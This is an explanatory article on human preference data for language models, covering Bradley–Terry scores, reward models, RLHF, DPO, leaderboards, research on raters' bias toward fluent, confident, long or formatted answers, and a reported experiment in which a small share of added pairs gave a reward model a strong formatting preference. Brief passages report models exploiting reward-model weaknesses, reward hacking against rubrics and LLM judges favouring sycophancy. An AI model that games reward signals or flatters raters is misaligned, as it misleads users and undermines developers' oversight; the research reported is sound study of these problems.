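# Human rater biases and what preference data measures

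## What is human preference data, and what is it used for?

Human preference data is a record of which answers people chose, or how they scored them, when shown answers to the same prompt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to train models to give answers that people like and to rank finished models against one another. The people who judge the answers, called raters, may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users.

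Lambert gives a typical example in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training such models. The prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Answer A, in rhymed couplets, describes a fish who circles a small bowl and finds endless wonders in it. Answer B rhymes only occasionally and is about the fish's three-second memory, which makes every lap feel new. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one and GPT-4o the other, in February 2025, and Lambert asks which is better without saying which model wrote which. A program could check the answer to a sum, but a poem has no answer key, so a person has to choose, which is much easier than writing a good poem.

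### How people give their judgments

The most common way to collect preference data is to have a rater choose between two answers. The rater may pick A or B outright or use a graded scale. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, that requires the rater to favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a win or loss before training. Raters can also score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5, and a developer can turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower one. The thumbs up and down buttons in many chat products record only whether a user liked or disliked a single answer. A pairwise comparison shows only that the rater judged one answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

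How much raters know and how long they spend vary a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Written instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help. Raters were to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rater following the instructions could have preferred one answer at the first stage and the other at the second.

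Newer datasets rely on specialists. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. People with relevant degrees judged answers to science questions, and people with software engineering experience judged code. Three to five annotators rated each pair of responses on a six-point scale, or could mark "neither response is valid", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

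Collecting preference data is slow and expensive. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to make a plain choice between two long answers. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) encouraged annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports and flagged anything under three. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

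Some preference data comes from ordinary users, who are unpaid and have no rubric. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where visitors type any prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Visitors can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). They can continue the conversation until they see a winner, and the site reveals the models' names only after they vote. Because visitors write their own prompts, they know what they wanted, while a paid annotator has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. However, each visitor decides alone what "better" means.

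### From choices to scores

To get from scattered choices to a number, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Equal scores give a 50% chance. If A leads by 0.405, then exp(−0.405) is 0.667, and 1 divided by 1.667 is 0.60, so A wins 60% of the time. Those odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405.

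Adding ten points to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. It can show that raters tend to choose one answer over another, but not that either answer is good. Score differences also add up. If A leads B by 0.405 and B leads C by the same amount, A must lead C by 0.81 and be chosen over it 69% of the time. But people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Lambert lists this among several ways human preferences break the assumptions behind a single score.

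### Training a model on the scores

A reward model is trained on preference data to predict the score a person would give an answer. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing the part that outputs the next word with one that outputs a single number. They run the model on both answers in a recorded comparison and put the two numbers into the Bradley–Terry formula to get the probability of the choice the rater actually made. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.51 if the model scores the rater's choice 0.405 above the other answer, and 0.92 if it scores that choice 0.405 below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

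Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In a test across groups of raters, the models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had been trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Both figures are close to the rate at which the training raters agreed with each other, which was 72.6%.

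Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model in the rater's place. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, over and over. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how much the drift costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it trained on. In 2022 the results were striking. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

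RLHF means training two models and generating fresh text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from a known fact: the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the score through the probabilities:

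r = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term takes a lot of computation to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term cancels. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the reward model's loss and train on the recorded pairs directly. If β is 0.1, a predicted win rate of 60% for the chosen answer means that the ratio of its probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 58-fold since training began. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and learns from the same human choices.

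### Turning votes into a leaderboard

A leaderboard uses the same method, except that each score belongs to a model instead of an answer. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. They also give less weight to each vote on a pair that the site shows often, because Arena deliberately pairs closely matched models. Each score has a margin of error, and a model's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose whole margin lies above its own.

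Published scores usually use the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). The 60% win rate from the worked example equals a lead of about 70 points. That paper's analysis counts a tie as half a win for each side and leaves out "both bad" votes, so the ranking depends little on whether either answer was useful. Some leaderboards also apply style control, which estimates scores with length and formatting held statistically constant.

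### Preference data in 2026

Reinforcement learning no longer relies mostly on human choices. Where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against tests, developers reward correctness directly. For open-ended work, they increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model mark the answer against each item in place of a person. This model is called an LLM judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the marks combine into one reward, which depends heavily on the quality of the judge. A rubric still only approximates quality. In experiments reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training.

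NVIDIA still uses human preferences in training, alongside checkable rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of reinforcement learning on 21 kinds of task, largely with checkable rewards, followed by a stage of software engineering and then a stage of RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. The reward model used for RLHF, and also in the main stage, was trained on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, a set of Arena votes, and newly collected human judgments. Votes cast to compare two chatbots can therefore affect how another is trained. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar approach, with checkable rewards for some tasks and a reward model trained on pairs of answers for the rest.

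Many reward models are now generative, meaning they write out their reasoning about two answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used this type because studies had found that it handled unfamiliar answers better than a plain Bradley–Terry reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger language models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that substantial failures remained even with a generative one, so NVIDIA built a bigger one. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the data for the leading commercial models is unknown.

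### Error, bias and taste

If 60 out of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.405 higher than B. The difference is the same whatever the raters' reasons, which may have little to do with A's merit.

One possibility is that A is better and some of the 40 made random errors, such as misreading it, losing patience or clicking the wrong button. People do contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in only 68.0% of them, though some may have had no stable preference to begin with. Random errors shrink the gap between the scores but don't change their order, because they average out over many raters. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%.

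Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that raters share. Suppose responses A and B are equally good but A is longer, and raters as a group tend to prefer longer responses whether or not the extra words help. That tendency alone can give A 60% of the votes, and a hundred thousand more votes would only measure its lead more precisely. A reward model trained on those votes cannot distinguish this lead from one due to better quality.

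The split may also reflect taste. If sixty people prefer a rhyming poem about a goldfish and forty prefer a looser one, neither group is wrong. A single score then favors the sixty, so using it means choosing whose taste to serve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

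Asking the same people again exposes random error, but it cannot separate bias from taste, because both persist. Separating them requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from the votes. Rating instructions supply part of that standard. InstructGPT's raters were told to penalize rambling, and the HelpSteer3 raters had to check whether code had enough comments, so length and layout were partly matters of quality on those tasks. Where the instructions give no guidance, bias, taste and error are harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which even the three closest raters differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that a rater had missed something. They therefore removed taste and error together without knowing which was which. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high agreement in the remaining data.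 But high agreement doesn't rule out bias, because raters who share a bias will tend to agree with one another.

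## Why do people judge a text by how it is presented?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together can't see whether the answer is accurate without checking it, which might take twenty minutes with a reference book. But they notice immediately that it has tidy headings, gives a dose in milligrams and doesn't hedge.

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model, in which people judge a quality through cues they can observe, as if through a lens. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is how closely it tracks the quality, and a utilization, which is how heavily people rely on it. Presentational bias arises when people rely on a cue more than its validity for the task justifies.

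Later researchers turned the model into an equation. In its simplest form, which assumes that cues are the only thing connecting the judgments to the quality, it is

correlation between judgments and quality = G × Re × Rs

Re is how well the best possible weighting of the cues predicts quality, Rs is how consistently the person applies their own weighting, and G is how closely that weighting matches the best one. Suppose the best weighting of the visible cues predicts accuracy with a correlation of 0.6 (Re = 0.6). A reader who uses that weighting (G = 1) with a consistency of 0.9 (Rs = 0.9) reaches a correlation of 0.54. Applying the same cues more carefully can't raise the correlation above 0.6, so a reader who wants to do better has to check the content.

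### Ease of reading

One cue is how easy a text feels to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colors that stood out against the white screen, such as red, and others were in fainter colors, such as yellow. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones true significantly more often.

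The color of the text has nothing to do with where a city is, so this is a clear example of people using an irrelevant cue. The effect is small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Alter and Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review that many other sources of ease, including simple wording and earlier exposure to related ideas, influence judgments in much the same way. Ease also affects judgments other than truth. Wänke and Hansen (2015) note in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people like things more when they find them easy to perceive.

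### Repetition

Reading a statement once makes it easier to read again, so repetition should make it more believable. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people three times, two weeks apart, how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and few college students would have known the answers. Some statements appeared each time. Belief in these repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

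Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it has held up well. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak or null results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). They had some concerns about the methods of 139 of the studies, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

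Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, did register theirs. Their 567 participants rated the truth of repeated statements at 4.52 on average and new ones at 4.14, and the difference appeared whether the delay was a few minutes, a day, a week or a month. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising with more repetitions.

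Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition increased belief even among people who knew the relevant facts or had an incentive to be accurate. Asking participants to rate a statement's accuracy when they first see it weakens the effect, and simply labeling the statement "false" can eliminate it. Ye and colleagues say that repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements, but Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, list highly implausible statements among those it affects.

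These experiments suggest that a rater may find a popular misconception easier to believe than an unfamiliar fact. Most of them used isolated statements, so they do not show that repeating a point within an answer makes the answer more convincing.

### Confidence

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two of the experiments showed that the advisers' confidence affected how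 knowledgeable they seemed.

People rely on confidence less when they can easily see who was right. In experiments from 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues gave participants evidence of whether an informant was confident when right and unsure when wrong, and participants used that evidence instead of confidence alone. One likely reason for the different result is that Price and Stone's students had to work out calibration by comparing a series of probabilities with what happened to the stocks, which is harder than noticing that a confident witness made a mistake. A rater comparing two anonymous chatbots usually has no track record to consult.

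Some people see very high confidence as a sign of less expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This makes sense for forecasts of stock prices or sports results, where an adviser who is almost certain may not understand how unpredictable the outcome is.

### First impressions and good delivery

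The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man's physique highly also tended to rate his intelligence and leadership highly. That correlation does not prove that one judgment influenced the others. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average.

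Nisbett and Wilson tested for influence directly by filming the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent, in two interviews. He was friendly and respectful toward students in one and cold in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of the 118 participants saw one version. Most who saw the friendly version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and very few of the second.

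To check that he hadn't just smiled more in the friendly interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. The difference in the main experiment therefore came from what he said and how he said it. The silent recordings could not show whether he had softened his accent, so the result for accent is less secure. Most participants denied that liking him had affected their other ratings.

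The effect extends to written work. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay substantially higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. The students had the essay in front of them and could have judged it on its merits. A rater who likes an answer's tone could likewise give it a higher score for accuracy.

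The most famous demonstration of style passing for substance is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Fox". Their hypothesis, as Knight describes it in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, was that an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if the content was meaningless. In Armstrong's (1980) account, the actor had an impressive fake biography and gave a talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", full of double talk, false logic and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, found it clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

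However, every audience heard nonsense from the same engaging speaker, so the study could not show how much the delivery contributed. A later experiment, whose abstract Discover magazine reprinted, varied both the content and the delivery. After watching a lecture, 207 students rated it and took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When it was engaging, their ratings did not reflect the amount of content. But students who saw engaging lectures also scored higher on the test, so the delivery deserved some of the credit they gave it.

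Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the original study with the original video and rejected the conclusion that Dr. Fox had seduced his audience into believing they had learned something. An audience can enjoy a talk, and even call it clear, without thinking it taught them anything. Similarly, a vote in preference data does not show whether the rater believed the answer or just enjoyed reading it.

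### Explanations that sound scientific

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more convincing. Participants read about a psychological finding and then a good or circular explanation of it, with or without the neuroscience. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The circular one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The versions with neuroscience added that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

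*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research on how adding neuroscience to an explanation affects its ratings. Weisberg and colleagues had 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts rate good and bad explanations, and all three groups preferred the good ones. Adding neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among the novices and students but not the experts, who rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was added. A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, confirmed a mild effect among laypeople.

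Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and people often prefer longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that they even prefer explanations that include an empty label for the phenomenon. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone did not account for the neuroscience effect. The result also should not be extended to brain images. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook found little evidence that brain images have an unusual influence on readers, and noted that Weisberg and colleagues had tested written information, not images.

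Väth and colleagues then ran their own preregistered online study, with 430 people whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. The added sentence raised ratings among people with less expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no evidence that the sentence helped bad explanations more than good ones. They were surprised by how little the quality of an explanation affected its rating. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and even some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

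Their classroom data show a different pattern. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored close to zero either way. The classroom data cover only this example, and online participants with similar education responded to it in much the same way. Whether an irrelevant cue helps, and how much, can therefore depend on the text, so an experiment with only a few texts could easily produce misleading results.

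### When long words backfire

If jargon can impress people, long words might too. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested whether this works.

Daniel Oppenheimer took six personal statements from applicants to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective he could with the longest suitable word in a thesaurus. He also made a milder version, replacing one eligible word in three. Seventy-one students each read one text, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. Their answers were combined into a score from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission). The originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully converted ones −2.1.

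Mechanically swapping in longer words may simply have made the writing worse, so in another experiment Oppenheimer replaced long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 for the simpler version and 4.26 for the original. He also compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and readers of the simpler one thought the author more intelligent. Telling readers that Descartes had written it made a much bigger difference, raising the ratings for both translations by more than 1.5 points.

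Oppenheimer argues that intelligence is hard to judge, so people partly judge how hard the text was to read instead. To test this without changing any words, he printed one essay in a hard-to-read font, and readers' rating of the author's intelligence fell from 4.50 to 4.04. He then printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner. Readers could now see why the text was hard to read, and they rated the author as more intelligent, at 5.0 instead of 4.0. They seem to have overcorrected for the bad printing.

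The evidence is weaker than five matching results suggest. Oppenheimer reports a statistically significant overall effect in each experiment, but the test statistics he gives for the personal statements and the Descartes translations correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The toner experiment had only 27 participants. All of them were Stanford students, and Oppenheimer suggests that experts might find jargon easy to read, or see its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider.

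A reference to the frontal lobe, as in the neuroscience experiments, can seem to supply a cause that the explanation was missing, while a needlessly long word only slows the reader down. How people respond to a feature depends on what they take it to mean, so they don't always prefer elaborate presentation.

### When cues are worth using

Relying on cues is often sensible. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease of reading can be a legitimate reason to believe something. People who know a subject can usually give more detail about it and have more reason to be confident. Even long words carry some information. Oppenheimer cites a study in which students who used more of them in class assignments tended to get better exam grades.

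Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should count. The odds that an answer is correct, after seeing the cue, are the original odds multiplied by

(share of correct answers with the cue) / (share of incorrect answers with the cue)

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that 60% of correct answers but only 30% of incorrect ones include precise figures. Precise figures are then twice as common in correct answers, so seeing them should raise a reader's estimate that an answer is correct from 50% to 67%. Now suppose people who don't know the answer learn to add precise figures, until 60% of incorrect answers have them. Precise figures are then equally common in correct and incorrect answers, so they are no longer evidence of accuracy. A reader who still uses the old rule will put the chance that such an answer is correct at 67% when it is 50%.

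People learn such rules from experience and can relearn them. *Reversing the Truth Effect* tested the idea that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. Participants first trained on statements for which this pattern no longer held. Afterward, they judged statements that were easier to process as less likely to be true, the reverse of the usual effect. In a further experiment, training on color contrast also reversed the effect of repetition. But participants could learn the new pattern only because they had evidence of which statements were true, and raters who never find out whether the answer they chose was correct lack that evidence.

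A cue therefore fails when writers or speakers can produce it without having the quality it normally indicates. The actor who played Dr. Fox could sound authoritative without knowing any game theory. A language model can write fluent, detailed and confident prose whether or not its claims are correct, so these features are weaker evidence of knowledge in its writing than in the writing of a person who had to do research to produce them.

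### Why bias should grow as checking gets harder

Suppose a reader has two estimates of an answer's quality, one from checking its content and one from its presentation. If their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance, a measure of how widely its errors spread. The weight on presentation is then

variance of the check / (variance of the check + variance of the presentation estimate)

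If the two estimates are equally reliable, presentation gets half the weight. If the check becomes harder and its error variance triples, presentation gets three quarters. When two answers are equally good but one looks two points better, the reader will favor the better-looking one by 1 point in the first case and by 1.5 in the second. In both cases the reader is combining the evidence in the best way for ordinary texts, so the larger bias doesn't come from carelessness. It arises because the better-looking answer in this pair has no real advantage.

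Some of the experiments fit this pattern. Irrelevant neuroscience impressed novices more than experts, and overconfident advisers lost their appeal when people could easily compare confidence with results. The illusory truth effect is an important exception because it persists among people who know the facts. This suggests that people don't always check a claim even when they can, which would explain why asking them to judge accuracy at the outset helps.

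Presentation should therefore affect preference data least when raters can run the code or look up the answer and have a reason to do so. It should matter most for long answers on technical subjects, when raters have little expertise or time.

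## Do raters prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers?

Two large studies differ on whether length helps an answer win. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 ratings from late 2023 and found that length mattered more than any other feature they measured. Each standard deviation of length added 5.56 points on a 100-point scale. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers about 49,000 votes from 2025 and 2026, the wordier answer did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.96 per standard deviation.

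### What the records show

In HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, the chosen and rejected texts are almost the same length on average. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words. Both averages appear to include the earlier turns of the conversation, which are the same on each side. Including them makes the gap smaller as a percentage but doesn't change the number of words.

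An average gap of three words is hard to interpret because it depends on how much the two answers in each pair differed in length. If one answer was always ten words longer, raters would have to pick it 64% of the time to produce the exact gap of 2.87 words. If it was always a hundred words longer, they would have to pick it only 51% of the time. Oprea and Bâra report that most pairs differed very little in length, so raters may have had a sizable preference for longer answers even though the average gap is small. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the length of each answer as an extra input, the share of choices it predicted correctly rose from 72% to 75%.

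Chatbot Arena votes show a clearer preference for longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 early Arena votes in *From Lists to Emojis* and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Winning answers also contained more lists and more bold text.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the more verbose answer in each pair, then compared those labels with people's choices. For every 100 pairs in the Arena data, people chose the more verbose answer about 16 more times than the less verbose one. The margin for more structured formatting was 17. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge the same pair, the margin for verbosity was 30 to 32 among experts and 37 among non-experts. This difference is consistent with the idea that people who can check the content rely less on presentation,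 though the experts still strongly favored the more verbose answer.

### Padding or completeness?

None of these figures shows that raters like length for its own sake, because a longer answer can also be more useful. If someone asks a chatbot how to change a flat tire, a 150-word answer has room to say that the wheel nuts should be loosened before the car is jacked up, which a 50-word answer might leave out. But if someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough, and a 150-word answer can only add padding, such as the city's climate and population.

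If 80% of raters choose the longer answer about the tire and 40% choose the longer answer about Canberra, the longer answer wins 60% of the time overall. Raters who chose the longer answer 60% of the time on every question would produce the same overall rate. The first group rewards useful instructions and mildly dislikes padding, while the second is biased toward length. The correlation between length and winning is the same for both groups, and a reward model that learned only this correlation would score the padded answer about Canberra above the shorter one.

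Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of completeness by holding completeness constant, but they would need a good way to measure it. Chen and colleagues measured how much information an answer contained by counting numbers and capitalized words per 100 words. This measure had almost no relationship with how factual and informative participants found the answers, so any completeness it missed could still show up as an effect of length. They also found that length had a larger effect when the participant's prompt was longer, as we would expect if longer answers are preferred partly because they address bigger questions.

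### Changing one feature at a time

A better approach is to make a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer to exaggerate one feature. For length, they told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any quirks that rewriting adds should appear in both.

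The researchers used 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online participants judged every feature except vagueness, which three of the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. Four reward models and three LLM judges then compared the same answers.

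People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Across all five features, the models favored the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

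Structure was an exception to those averages. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. A list can make an answer easier to follow, so this preference may be partly a judgment of quality. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, while the LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time and the reward models chose it less often than people did.

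The human results for length are less reliable than they look. The 33.7% figure matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. The raters also rarely agreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which gave an average of 71.9% for length. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, although the raters could also declare a tie, which would lower the score. The overall tilt against the longer version is still unlikely to be chance, but the verdict on any single pair is weak evidence.

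The rewriting also changed more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training", and the longer version added advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Readers may have disliked the pompous wording more than the extra words. Oppenheimer's experiments, in which needlessly long words made an author seem less intelligent, are consistent with this.

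The two methods give opposite results for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models, and answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. In the counterfactual pairs, people rejected the version with more jargon about four times in five. Jargon in ordinary answers may often come with real expertise, which would help the answer win even if readers found the jargon itself annoying. Both methods show a preference for structure. In the training data, structured answers had won 65.5% of the time against answers with no structure.

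### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang and colleagues counted individual kinds of formatting in Arena answers. They also took answers that contained a feature, removed it, and had several models choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored formatting would choose each version about half the time. The choices of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, were far from evenly split.

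| Feature | Share of winning Arena answers with it | Share of losing Arena answers with it | How often GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 80.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 88.8% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 86.8% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the Arena figures come from people choosing between answers that differed in many ways, while the last column comes from a model choosing between answers that differed in one. People might also have preferred the bold version nine times out of ten if Zhang and colleagues had asked them. The Arena votes give little sign of a preference for or against emojis and links, while GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored both.

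Open reward models varied more. ArmoRM scored the version with bold text higher 98% of the time but was neutral on lists. OffsetBias scored the version with a list higher 84% of the time, even though it had been trained to resist several known biases.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They removed every pair that contained a list or bold text from a dataset labeled by GPT-4, then trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Next, they added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The reward model chose the list 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. When similar pairs for bold text made up 0.7% of the data, the model chose the bold version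 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

This may help explain why reward models favor some features more than people do. Even if raters only slightly prefer a feature, their choices can include enough consistent examples for a model to learn a strong preference for it. However, the added pairs were unusually easy to learn from, because the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. In ordinary preference data, the answers also differ in other ways, and the formatted one sometimes loses. The same share of biased choices would probably have a weaker effect there.

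### Why the length results conflict

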